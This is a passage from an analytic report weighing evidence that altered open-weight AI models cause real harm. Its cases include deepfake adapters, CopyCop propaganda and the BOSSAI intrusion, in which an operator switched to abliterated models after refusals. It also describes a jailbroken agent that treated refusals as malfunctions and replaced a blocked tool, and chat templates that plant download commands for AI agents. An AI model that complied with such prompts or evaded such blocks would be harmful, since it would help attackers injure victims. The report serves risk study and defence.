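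A better base model, Flux, seems to have increased the supply. Uploads jumped in August 2024, the month it came out, and by December, 44 per cent of the new Flux adapters in the Civitai sample imitated real people. This fits Chan and colleagues' argument that easier retraining attracts more people, although the celebrity models came from only 2,804 accounts, one of which had uploaded 975 of them.

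All of these models reach the first level of evidence, because anyone could download them, but fewer reach the second. Of the celebrity models, 14.5 per cent had the tag "sexy", and fewer than 1 per cent had "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work). Of the 2,083 models in the sample that the researchers read by hand, 257 had titles that suggested sexual content, usually because the subject was a performer in pornography. Civitai banned sexual images of real people, so uploaders had a reason to hide a model's purpose. The downloads suggest strong demand but do not show what anyone made.

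Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, studied the same site over almost the same period and reached a similar total by a different method. They counted the adapters that Civitai itself had flagged as models of real people and found 33,804, or 15 per cent of all adapters on the site. The two counts largely cover the same files, so adding them would count many files twice, but their agreement makes both more credible. Software extracted 16,078 different names from the flagged adapters, though this number is approximate because many uploaders had disguised names by replacing letters with digits.

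Wagner and Cetinic also report that the share of "not safe for work" images on Civitai rose from 41 per cent in January 2023 to 80 per cent in December 2024. These include pictures with revealing clothes or violence, so the share does not measure abuse. Most of the images probably show nobody real, because the site did not allow sexual images of real people. Anyone who made such images with a downloaded adapter would have had to share them elsewhere.

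Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, but similar adapters remain available on Hugging Face. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described one user who offered more than a dozen adapters for making fake nude images of people in and around politics. The targets included a former member of President Trump's cabinet, sitting members of Congress from both parties and one of the country's top judges. The file names showed that the adapters were meant for a model used mainly to make pornography.

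These adapters reach the second level because their purpose was explicit. Transformer did not report any images made with them. It found an adapter aimed at Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a member of Congress who had spoken in 2024 about the effect of seeing sexual deepfakes of herself, but no evidence connects the images she saw to that adapter. Most of the accounts Transformer had identified a year earlier were still open, although Hugging Face had removed some or all of their models.

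### What people ask image editors to do

Outsiders cannot observe how people use adapters at home, but some tools run online. Hugging Face hosts demonstrations called Spaces, where visitors can try a model in their browser. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) audited these Spaces for AI Forensics, a European non-profit.

The researchers used a language model to read the source code of the most popular Spaces for generating images and video, and found that 3 per cent checked the output for explicit content and none checked what users typed or uploaded. They then identified nine models behind the leading image-editing Spaces and asked each to undress the person in a picture. They used an AI-generated picture to avoid harming anyone, and made one plain request without attempting a jailbreak. Seven of the nine complied.

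This proved that the tools would do it, which is the first level of evidence. To learn whether people wanted them to, Bouchaud and Semenzin set up decoy image-editing Spaces and recorded what visitors requested. The decoys had ordinary descriptions with no hint of sexual content. They returned an error message to every visitor and never produced an image.

In one week the decoys received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. Another language model classified them, and the researchers checked some of its decisions by hand. It labelled 73 per cent of the requests (about 790) as sexual. Of those, 83 per cent (about 655) were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in an uploaded picture, and 95 per cent of the people in those pictures were women. About 53 of the sexual requests concerned a child.

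The experiment is the best evidence that people try to use open image models in this way. It comes close to the third level, observed use, but it recorded only attempts because the decoys were not working tools. The researchers could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people and how many were AI-generated. They regard 73 per cent as a minimum, because tools that advertise undressing would attract more such requests. But they did not record accounts, so a few visitors may have sent many of the requests, and some may have reworded a request and tried again after getting an error.

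The audit does not identify which of the nine models, if any, somebody had fine-tuned. A general image editor can undress people because its developer trained it on enough pictures of bodies and did not teach it to refuse. If no user altered the models, the seven failures reflect badly on developers and Hugging Face but do not support the forecast. The same search also found Spaces that people had built specifically for undressing, and posts comparing such services on price and on how well they preserved the victim's face. These Spaces and posts clearly advertise harm, but the services may also run on unaltered models.

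### Images of children

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, has legal permission to look at suspected abuse images so that it can have them removed. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) counts 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. In October 2026 the IWF announced that it had found more AI images in six months than in the whole of the previous year (IWF, 2026; numbers in Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*).

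| Period | AI-generated still images | AI-generated videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | 4,512 | 3,443 |
| January to June 2026 | 6,310 | not part of the announced figure |

The 2024 figure for images is an estimate based on IWF's *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026), which puts the combined total for 2025 at 14 per cent above the 2024 total. That implies about 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all still images. If so, still images fell by about a third in 2025 while videos rose enormously, and the 40 per cent increase in 2026 is measured from an unusually low year. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* suggests that some offenders had switched to video as more open-source video models became available.

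These totals depend partly on where the analysts search and on what the public reports, so they are not estimates of how much such material exists. AI material was also a small part of the charity's work in 2025. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives 491 reports that contained it, roughly one in 600 of the 311,610 confirmed reports of all kinds listed in IWF's *Internet Watch Foundation Annual Report 2025*.

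None of the totals counts fine-tuned open models separately from other tools, so the evidence about these models comes from what analysts have seen in offenders' forums. IWF calls open-source models offenders' "tool of choice" but gives no percentage. In December 2025 its analysts found 202 models in a single dark-web forum. Some imitated identified victims of abuse, child actors or young athletes. Such a model has no innocent purpose, so the collection reaches at least the second level. Discussions in which offenders shared models had been viewed tens of thousands of times, though a view is weaker evidence of use than a download.

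The fourth level requires a victim, and these cases have several. IWF has found free adapters that offenders trained on abuse images of a survivor it calls Olivia, who is now in her twenties. Its analysts also keep finding new AI-generated images of survivors they recognise, some more severe than the original photographs. These cases show the strongest connection between a user-made model and harm to a particular person. Training an adapter on a survivor's abuse images uses her abuse again without her consent, even if investigators cannot match a later image to the adapter. Some generated images carry a record of the model that made them, but many do not.

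Children also report fake images themselves. Report Remove, a service the charity runs with the helpline Childline, received 420 reports of suspected faked imagery in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). By the end of June, analysts had confirmed that 268 reports contained illegal material with suspected fakes, according to *Hundreds of British under 18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026), a notice from the British safeguarding board ESCB. These are documented victims, but the figures include ordinary photo editing as well as AI, and nobody has established which tool made each image.

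The best-known school cases involve ready-made tools, which users do not have to train. In Spain in 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims of undressing apps, and investigators identified 11 boys who had made or shared the pictures.

Model hubs have had some success in keeping out models that depict children. Hawkins and colleagues found none on Civitai that produced realistic pictures of minors. The site had reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for abuse images and removing another five to ten models a month. Enforcing a ban at upload evidently keeps such models out of ordinary users' search results, though offenders may have moved to forums where no company moderates uploads.

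### What fine-tuning adds to older tools

Wagner and Cetinic cite a 2019 report by the company Deeptrace, published three years before Stable Diffusion came out, which found that 96 per cent of deepfakes online were already pornographic. Kapoor and colleagues nevertheless judged in 2024 that open models added considerable risk. The alternatives to open models have since improved, so estimates of the added risk depend increasingly on which tool serves as the comparison.

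| Tool | What the abuser needs | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Photo editing by hand | A photograph, and skill and time for every image | Hardly anyone before the image is shared |
| Hosted app or chatbot | A photograph and an account or connection | The company, which can refuse, keep records and report users |
| Unaltered open image editor | A photograph and a web demo or good computer | The host of a web demo, but nobody on a private computer |
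| Adapter for one person | A ready-made file, or about 20 photographs to train one | A hub can delete public copies, but nobody can see private use |

An adapter saves a great deal of work compared with editing images by hand, because one person can train it for thousands of strangers to use. Chan and colleagues called this saving *a*.

An adapter has much less advantage over a hosted app when the target is a classmate and one photograph is enough. Around the end of 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok made images of people undressed, including children, at users' request, and no user had retrained it. Masnick describes this in a July 2026 post under Techdirt's *csam* tag. An adapter still gives more control over the result, but many abusers may not want or need it.

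The two kinds of tool also seem to be used against different people. Only 3.6 per cent of requests to the AI Forensics decoys involved recognisable individuals, whereas most of the popular adapters on Civitai imitated actors and musicians. Fine-tuning may therefore add more to the abuse of famous women than of schoolgirls. This conclusion is tentative because neither dataset would include adapters that people make privately of someone they know.

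For offenders who make abuse images of children, the main advantage of an open model is secrecy. IWF's analysts saw offenders warn one another against online services that might keep data or identify them, and some forums ban members who use such services. The fear is well founded, since Masnick reports that police have arrested several people for making abuse images with Grok, in some cases after its sister company X reported them. Using a downloaded model triggers no such report. The arrests also show that some offenders use hosted tools anyway, so a count of offenders in specialist forums may overstate how much other offenders depend on open models.

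Fine-tuning may also contribute to undressing in a less visible way. One of the 30 most downloaded adapters in Wagner and Cetinic's data had a name that referred to undressing people and was not tied to any particular person. A paid app could use an adapter like this without its customers knowing that they were using a fine-tuned open model. Nobody has published a count of the apps that work this way, so it is unclear how many victims of undressing apps were harmed through community fine-tuning rather than other methods.

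### Laws on images and on the tools that make them

American federal law covers the images more clearly than the models. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish real or synthetic intimate images of people without their consent (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2026). A second part, which took effect a year later, requires websites and apps that host users' content to let people request the removal of such images. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, enforces this duty (FTC, 2026). A platform has 48 hours to remove an image and its duplicates, and each violation can cost $53,088, according to *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick.

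The FTC has sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer undressing tools. It objected to the lack of a way for victims to request removal of images, not to the tools themselves. Similarly, a woman who finds an adapter of herself on a hub can demand removal of any sexual sample images next to it, but the Act probably doesn't give her the right to have the adapter deleted.

Minnesota has gone further and banned undressing technology. xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law, arguing that it is unconstitutional. In a post under Techdirt's *nudify* tag, Masnick condemns the apps but agrees that the law is far too broad. A ban on tools is harder to write than a ban on images because a general image editor has many lawful uses.

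British law targets the tools as well as the images. Creating a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent is illegal. By June 2026 Parliament had also passed a ban on distributing tools for making them, but according to Transformer the government had yet to bring it into force. The law on children is stricter. bdnews24's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026) reports that adapting or distributing a model designed to generate abuse images is now a crime, which covers both the person who trains an adapter and the person who shares it. The government has also moved to let bodies such as IWF test whether AI models can generate such images, because testing could itself produce illegal images.

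As of March 2026, no US federal law explicitly made such models illegal, although prosecutors could charge people who used them to make abuse images. The EU was still negotiating a directive that would ban creating, fine-tuning, possessing or sharing the models.

The European Parliament approved a ban on undressing tools on 16 June 2026 as part of changes to the EU's AI Act. It covers AI systems designed to make intimate images of people without their consent, and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against making such images. Bouchaud and Semenzin gave its starting date as 2 December 2026, but in July the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, still had to adopt it formally. The requirement for safeguards could matter more than the ban on purpose-built tools, because it might apply to general editors like the seven that complied in the audit. It is less clear how a regulator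 would apply the requirement to an anonymous hobbyist's adapter, which has no safeguards of its own and does nothing until someone attaches it to another developer's model.

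## Harms so far: crime, propaganda and extremism

A sexual deepfake at least shows who its victim is, but investigators can rarely tell which model wrote a scam message or a propaganda article. They tend to find out only when the person behind it makes a mistake. Even then, the case supports the forecast only if somebody had altered the model, and the alteration added harm only if an ordinary model or an older method would have worked less well.

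### CopyCop's fake news sites

CopyCop is a Russian network of websites that pose as local newspapers, political parties and fact-checkers in other countries. John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs it with support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (September 2025) identified two uncensored 8-billion-weight versions of Meta's Llama 3 as the likely source of many of the network's articles, based on several clues, some stronger than others.

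| Clue | What it supports |
|---|---|
| An article on a fake American site included a leftover note from the model, giving its "knowledge cutoff" as January 2023 | A model of roughly Llama 3's age, altered or not |
| In a French television interview, Dougan showed a script that calls Ollama | A model on the network's own servers |
| A website linked to Dougan had a login page for software used to chat with such models | The same |
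| At a Moscow round table in January 2025, Dougan mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama | Removed refusals |
| The two versions were the most popular of their kind on Hugging Face and Ollama | Which uncensored version it was, but only as a guess |

There is fairly good evidence that CopyCop uses an uncensored Llama model, though it depends heavily on Dougan's own words, and the evidence for these two versions in particular is weak. Recorded Future calls both likely in its summary, but in its detailed account it says only that CopyCop is "potentially" using one of them. It also gives the base model there as Llama 3.1, while both files are named after Llama 3. The guess is at least plausible, because one of the two belongs to the Dolphin family, which 10a Labs found in many other applications.

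Dougan also said he had asked the Russian state news agency TASS for articles on which to fine-tune Western models. Nobody has shown that he did any fine-tuning. If he used one of the two named versions unchanged, he relied on work that a stranger had shared, much as Chan and colleagues expected.

Recorded Future counted over 300 new CopyCop sites in 2025, including 94 aimed at Germany's election that February. CopyCop also began publishing in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. However, many of the sites did very little. Of 35 sites for American readers, only six had carried CopyCop's own stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 republished rewritten news, which makes a site look established before the network uses it for its own stories.

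Recorded Future says the operation's false stories routinely reach categories three and four on the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far influence operations spread. Category three means a story has moved between communities on several platforms, and category four means it has reached the mainstream media. The scale does not measure whether the stories changed anyone's mind or vote.

It's also doubtful that the altered model explains much of this spread. The network is best known for deepfake videos and staged interviews with supposed whistleblowers, which paid or sympathetic influencers pass on. The language model mostly produces the ordinary news around this material. It did handle at least one of the false stories, a June 2025 "exclusive" about a planned Russian attack on Ukraine. The story ended with the model's remarks about its own rewriting, and other Russian networks then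 spread it.

An unaltered Llama would probably have rewritten most of these articles, since rewriting news is a routine request. By running a model on its own servers, CopyCop avoids the risk of a company closing its account, but an unaltered model would give it the same protection. Recorded Future thinks the uncensored models hindered the network, because they followed instructions poorly and left embarrassing notes in published articles. A model of this size might have made the same mistakes with its refusals intact.

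CopyCop therefore meets the third level of evidence, observed use, though there is some doubt about exactly which model it used. The added harm is unproven and may be small.

### Criminal chatbot services

People have sold chatbots for crime since 2023, under names such as WormGPT and FraudGPT. The seller can run an uncensored open-weight model or forward each request to a mainstream model with a jailbreak prompt added. Customers see the same chat window in both cases and have little way of checking which model they are using, so a seller who claims to have trained a criminal model may only be reselling a company's chatbot at a higher price.

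Zilong Lin and colleagues (2024) gave the first systematic account of this trade in *Malla*, their term for malicious services built on language models. They examined 212 of these services and identified eight underlying models, including commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic and uncensored open ones. They also recovered 182 prompts for getting round companies' safeguards, which suggests that reselling access to commercial models was common. All the models in the study are now obsolete, and the market may have changed since.

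Later evidence is patchier. In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two chatbots sold under the WormGPT name. One ran on xAI's Grok and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. Both relied on instructions telling the model to ignore its usual rules, although Cato thought the seller of the Mixtral chatbot might also have fine-tuned it. Two chatbots are too few to represent the whole market, and there seems to be no current count of how many services use an altered model and how many resell a mainstream one.

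A company that discovers a reseller can close the reseller's account and stop the service, at least until the reseller opens another, but nobody can do this to a seller who runs an uncensored model on rented or private machines.

Criminals may also need such sellers less than before. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* quotes Roye Bass, an analyst at the security company Halcyon, who says attackers can download GLM-5.2 and build their own tools for phishing and fraud. Hackers on Russian-language forums discussed how easily they could jailbreak it. Some found they only had to say they wanted to protect their company from attack. If that works, they don't need to retrain the model.

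The forum evidence for altered models is weaker. NPR describes a cybercrime forum user who wanted help getting round a model's safeguards to make scam calls. Another user recommended Heretic, the program that automates abliteration. This shows that criminals know about the method, but not that the first user followed the advice or called anyone. The malicious applications that 10a Labs counted on GitHub are likewise evidence that tools exist and are advertised, not that anyone has used them for fraud.

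In June 2026, Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint told Axios that many of the AI-written attacks and malicious programs researchers find in use "just aren't that good right now". He thinks criminals want to use AI on a much larger scale than their skills allow. GLM-5.3 has come out since then, and better models may reduce the skill criminals need.

### Break-ins during 2026

The clearest example of criminal use of altered models came to light in November 2026. *BOSSAI*, an investigation by the security company Acronis, describes a lone operator in Taiwan who directed 12 AI agents against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. An AI agent is a model connected to software tools so it can carry out a series of steps with little supervision. According to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026), the agents took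 data from or broke into systems at about ten organisations in Taiwan, Mexico and Thailand.

The identification is much firmer than in the CopyCop case because the operator had left a server with more than 90,000 files open to the internet. The files included the agents' conversations, the operator's commands and the victims' data, so researchers could see which requests each model had complied with.

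Commercial models helped the operator build the system but refused every request to find or exploit a weakness. Chinese open-weight models also refused, some with lectures on cyber law. The operator then switched to abliterated models on local machines and used them to run almost all of the attacks.

Removing refusals clearly mattered here, since the operator gave up capable models that would not comply for weaker ones that would. Acronis found the abliterated models less effective and short of computing power. They produced more material than one person could handle and made frequent mistakes. A scanning tool reported a nonexistent critical flaw at Taiwan's disaster-response centre, and some agents skipped a Honduran military base because they classified it as outside their task.

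Most of the methods that worked were in use long before language models existed. The agents got into a dispatch-software supplier's database with its default password, and took data from three Thai universities and a Taiwanese lender by SQL injection, entering database commands into a web page that fails to check them. The altered models probably let one person try far more targets than they could by hand, but a free scanning program can also try many targets.

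The operator might not have needed altered weights either. Several commercial models asked for proof that the work was legal, and Acronis does not know how they would have responded to a forged letter of authorisation. In Anthropic's tests, a false cover story worked on the unaltered GLM-5.3 more than half the time.

The victims are real, though accounts differ on how much data was stolen from them. The agents copied emergency dispatch records covering seven districts of Taipei, with times, types of incident and street-level locations. They also found a platform that exposed patients' heart readings and video from ambulances without requiring a login. Acronis says in its summary that the operator stole medical data, but The Hacker News points out that in its detailed account of the platform, Acronis says only that the records were exposed.

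A police case in Taiwan may be another example of harm. The Epoch Times' *駭客竊資售殯葬業者 兩駭客遭羈押* (2026), from its Taiwanese edition, says hackers had used an AI agent since April to obtain ambulance dispatch information, including calls about cardiac arrests, and sold it to funeral businesses. A court ordered two people detained. Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026) discusses the arrests alongside the BOSSAI findings, but nobody has confirmed that both concern the same operation. The police have three suspects, while Acronis is confident that BOSSAI had one operator.

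In another intrusion from the same month, the attacker used a jailbreak prompt and did not alter the model. *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an agent that ran on DeepSeek Flash, a Chinese model, with a prompt of about 78,000 characters. The prompt included an instruction to treat any refusal as a malfunction, and the transcripts contain no refusals. When security software blocked one of the agent's tools, the agent wrote a replacement. It reported reaching millions of patient records, but the researchers do not say whether they checked this with any victim.

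In this case too, investigators could identify the model because the attacker had left a directory open. They report no change to the weights. The jailbroken agent seems to have been more capable than BOSSAI's abliterated ones, so a long prompt may sometimes be more useful to an attacker than a damaged model. However, two cases with different operators and targets are too few for a fair comparison.

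Several other incidents involved AI models but don't show that anyone altered one. In August 2026 an Israeli security firm described an autonomous attack on Taiwan's government by suspected Chinese hackers. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, reports that the hackers built the tool from open-source software, and TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* mentions eight AI models. Putting open-source software around a model does not alter the model. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an agent that takes over models people have left exposed on the internet and uses them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency.

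BOSSAI therefore appears to be the only publicly documented intrusion of 2026 in which an attacker clearly relied on altered weights. It shows that someone has used such a model for serious crime, but one case doesn't establish a trend.

### Extremists' claims and a demonstration for lawmakers

The evidence on extremism is weaker. A member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the type and amount of explosives needed to destroy Trump Tower. NPR reported the claim, citing the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit that monitors extremist groups.

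This is a claim of use, which is weaker evidence than observed use. By "uncensored", the person could have meant an abliterated model, a commercial service with few rules or a jailbroken chatbot. The person may also have invented the story to impress or encourage others. Even if it is true, nobody outside the chat room knows whether the answer was correct or whether the person took any further step.

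In late April 2026, NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre, demonstrated abliterated models to members of the US House of Representatives. Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said afterwards that it was frightening how easily people could get such software "on kind of the black market". NPR noted that the models are openly available on Hugging Face, and the tools for making them on GitHub.

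A demonstration of this kind shows that a harmful tool is available, which is the first level of evidence. For example, it can show lawmakers that a model will answer a question about bombs. But it has no comparison group, and researchers who know what a good answer looks like are not a fair substitute for an isolated teenager.

Extremists have also used mainstream chatbots that still had their safeguards, so attackers do not have to wait for a model without refusals. By July 2026 the organisation Tech Against Terrorism had recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI gave practical help. They involved at least 11 tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The total does not separate altered models from ordinary ones, and the attacks linked to deaths might have succeeded without AI.

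### Malware in uncensored models

In November 2026, Hugging Face disabled five malicious repositories that targeted people looking for uncensored models. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, describes finding them in a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site. People had downloaded them 2,428 times. The harm came from other parts of the file, not from anything the models had learned.

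GGUF is the usual format for compressed models that run on home computers. Besides the weights, each file contains a chat template, a short program that formats the conversation as input for the model. Whoever publishes the file can change the template without changing the weights.

One uploader, Mir2k, added a Windows program that gives an attacker remote control of the computer. Mir2k put it after the end of the weights, in a part of the file that software does not read when it loads the model. The program did nothing by itself, but on 26 November Mir2k changed the chat templates so that the model would begin every answer with a command for the user to run. The command would extract the program from the model file and start it. Antivirus software could easily miss the program, especially in the second model, where Mir2k had compressed it.

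The other uploader, timdedid, targeted AI agents. When a user's message contained a certain phrase, the template secretly added an instruction to download and run a script. An agent with command-line access might follow it. This behaves much like a backdoor, but it was in the template, so Düzgün could rebuild a clean file with exactly the same weights.

Düzgün acknowledges that the 2,428 downloads cannot be counted as 2,428 victims, despite the report's title. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November got the hidden program but not the template that would prompt them to start it. Others may have received the version with the template and ignored the command. The report shows that the files were malicious and that people downloaded them, but it does not identify anyone whose computer was infected.

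The same trick works with an ordinary model, so this does not count as harm from fine-tuning. But uncensored models may make good bait, because people who want one are used to downloading files from unknown uploaders and may expect the model to produce suspicious commands. One of the Mir2k files borrowed the name of HuiHui AI, a well-known maker of abliterated models.

The American company Prime Intellect ran a DeepSeek model for its customers. *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an intruder replaced it with a version whose refusals had been reduced or removed. Only the weights changed; the chat template and the rest of the setup stayed the same. For just over two days in early November, customers who had chosen a model with safeguards were using one that refused almost nothing.

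The company has confirmed that an altered model was in use there. The intruder's motive and any harm to customers remain unclear, but the incident shows that altered weights can reach people who never looked for them. Those people would not be counted in a hub's downloads.

### Harms that nobody has documented

No public investigation has traced the gravest harms predicted in the forecast to an altered model. The table lists these harms and the nearest recorded case for each.

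| Harm | Nearest documented case | What investigators would notice |
|---|---|---|
| A mass-casualty attack planned with a community fine-tune | A boast in a pro-ISIS chat room | The attack, almost certainly, but the model only if they examine the attacker's devices |
| A cyberattack that kills people or causes very large losses | BOSSAI's theft of dispatch records | The damage, but often not the model |
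| A fraud victim's loss | A forum tip to use Heretic for scam calls | The loss if the victim reports it, and hardly ever the model |
| A changed election result | CopyCop's articles | How far a story spread, but not how many votes it changed |
| An injury caused by a model that someone weakened by accident | Lower safety scores in some shared models | Perhaps nothing, if the user does not know that the model has changed |

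The earlier calculation of what missing evidence can show used a single probability, *p*, that investigators would find misuse if it existed. For altered models this requires two discoveries:

*p* = P(they notice the harm) × P(they trace the model, given that they notice)

Suppose investigators would certainly notice a terrorist attack and would identify an altered model half the time. Then *p* is 0.5, and finding no such case lowers an initial probability of 50 per cent to 33 per cent. For fraud, suppose victims report half of their losses and police trace the model in one in 50 reported cases. Then *p* is 0.01, and finding no case leaves the probability at almost 50 per cent. These inputs are only illustrative, but they show why the absence of a traced fraud is very weak evidence. If a kind of attack has never happened, there is no model to trace, so the absence of any large AI-assisted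 chemical attack is stronger evidence than the absence of a traced model.

A victim's own records may not show whether an attacker used an altered model. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) stated that Hugging Face did not know whether a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open one was responsible. It turned out to be an unreleased OpenAI model, which was neither. Hugging Face has unusual expertise in AI and was examining an attack on its own systems, but it could not have identified an altered model if there had been one.

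Investigators are also more likely to discover that a suspect used a mainstream chatbot than a downloaded model. The company that runs a chatbot may have the suspect's conversations, which police can request. To find a downloaded model, police need the suspect's computer and a reason to look for model files on it. Published cases will therefore understate the role of open models compared with closed ones, though nobody knows by how much.

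The people behind the best-documented cases were all careless. Dougan showed a script on television, and the operators of BOSSAI and the DeepSeek attack left their files publicly accessible. If investigators identify the model used in only one intrusion out of ten, a single known case would suggest about ten in total. With so little data, the true number could be anything from one to more than 50.

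Even 50 would be few compared with the number of downloads. ThreatDown, a security company, found 22 million downloads in 30 days across more than 6,000 models labelled as free of safeguards. These figures don't give a rate of crime per user, but they make it very unlikely that more than a tiny share of downloads leads to a serious break-in. They are much weaker evidence about scams and harassment, because a person with an uncensored model could carry out many of these without anyone asking what software was involved.

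## Detecting a harmful fine-tune from its data, weights or answers

An investigator studying a crime months later can rarely tell whether someone had altered the model used in it. A person who has the model or its training data has a much better chance. Fine-tuning services are in the best position because they have the customer's data, the original model and the fine-tuned model, and they can refuse to release the fine-tuned model.

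| Check | What the checker needs | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Screening the data | The training examples | A fine-tuning service |
| Testing answers | A way to put questions to the model | Almost anyone |
| Comparing internal activity | The weights of both the original and the altered model | A service, or a downloader who knows which original it was |
| Auditing agent | The training examples and answers from both models | A service |
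| Introspection adapter | The altered weights and an adapter built for the same original | A service, or a downloader if someone has published such an adapter |

### Filtering the training data

The cheapest time for a service to stop a harmful model is before training it. Microsoft's filter checks the training examples for categories of harm such as hate, violence and self-harm. If the filter stops a training job, the customer learns which categories the data failed and pays nothing.

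Such filters miss a lot. In 2023 OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only about a fifth of Qi and colleagues' openly harmful examples, and many later attacks use no openly harmful examples. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), Egler, Schulman and Carlini reproduced eight such attacks on OpenAI's models through the company's own service, and all eight got past its safeguards. They also fine-tuned five harmless models for comparison.

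The researchers ran the eight harmful datasets through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged nothing in most of them. The two with the most flags were adapted from HelpSteer, an ordinary collection of instructions and answers, and the tool flags about 11 per cent of the original HelpSteer. One flagged passage was a reflection on death. One of the two datasets contained ten harmful examples hidden among 990 from HelpSteer, and the tool flagged none of the ten. A service that rejected every dataset with a flagged example would therefore have turned away people using HelpSteer and accepted most of the attackers.

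The filter fails because it checks only the content of each example, and examples with nothing objectionable in them can still teach a model harmful behaviour. One such example is a chatbot promising to obey. A filter for hate and violence would also pass programs with security flaws, although training on thousands of them can cause emergent misalignment. People can also disguise harmful training data in ways that defeat both the filter and some of the later checks.

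Customers cannot always tell why a file failed. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reports that OpenAI rejected a file as unsafe even though almost all of the dataset had passed the public moderation tool. OpenAI might have used a stricter filter for training or added up small risks across the whole file.

### Scoring examples by their effect on the model

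For each training example, the training program calculates how to change the weights to make the example's answer more probable. This set of changes is the example's gradient. Two examples that look unrelated can have similar gradients, so a service could look for examples whose gradients resemble those of known unsafe answers.

A full gradient has a number for every weight, which is too much to store for a million examples. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, calculate it only for the last four blocks of a model's layers and compress the result for each layer into two lists of 32 numbers, u and v. The similarity of examples a and b is then

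s(a, b) = Σ (u_a · u_b)(v_a · v_b)

where the sum runs over the layers and each dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. With eight data-centre chips, they processed all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, in about an hour.

They tested the idea on 6,000 programs with security flaws and 6,000 similar programs without them. The usual measure for such a test is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC was 0.865 with a Mistral model and 0.604 with a Qwen model.

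Neither figure would be good enough for flagging individual examples. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.865 means that a threshold with a 1 per cent false-positive rate would catch about 22 per cent of the flawed programs. With an AUC of 0.604, it would catch under 3 per cent. An average over a whole dataset might be more informative, but honest datasets also differ from one another, and Reddy and colleagues did not test whether averages would separate them from harmful ones. They also calculated the gradients with models that had already become misaligned and compared them with those models' own harmful answers. A service would have neither the misaligned models nor their answers before training.

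Their second experiment was closer to what a service could do. They used a small model to compare Tulu 3 with 43,469 unsafe answers from another dataset, removed the 20% of Tulu 3 most similar to those answers, and trained other models on the rest. They then attacked these models with GCG, a program that searches for text to add to a harmful request until the model complies.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded after training on all of Tulu 3 | After an AI judge removed a fifth by content | After removing a fifth by gradient |
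|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The models mostly kept their abilities. Removing examples based on their effect clearly worked better than removing them based on their content, though many attacks still succeeded against all three models. Gradient-based removal took out a disproportionate number of failed computer programs and simple arithmetic stories, which few people would think to look for. The method cleans a dataset but does not detect attackers. It removes a fifth of any dataset, however harmless, so it has no meaningful false-positive rate.

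*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* compares each example with two reference points. The researchers train one copy of a model to be safer and another on harmful material, and record the direction in which the weights move each time. An example's score is

risk = alignment with the harmful direction − alignment with the safe direction

To test the scores, the researchers ranked the examples in Alpaca and Dolly, drew a thousand from each of five risk levels, and fine-tuned a separate model on each set. A Qwen model with 8 billion weights gave harmful answers to 71 per cent of the test questions after training on the riskiest thousand from Dolly, and to 3 per cent after training on the safest thousand. The rate fell at every step from riskiest to safest in 10 of 12 combinations of model, dataset and harmful direction. Scores from the small Qwen model also correctly ranked the damage to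 a model with 32 billion weights, so a service could do the scoring with little compute. This method doesn't set a threshold for rejecting data either, and the researchers tested it only on data widely considered harmless.

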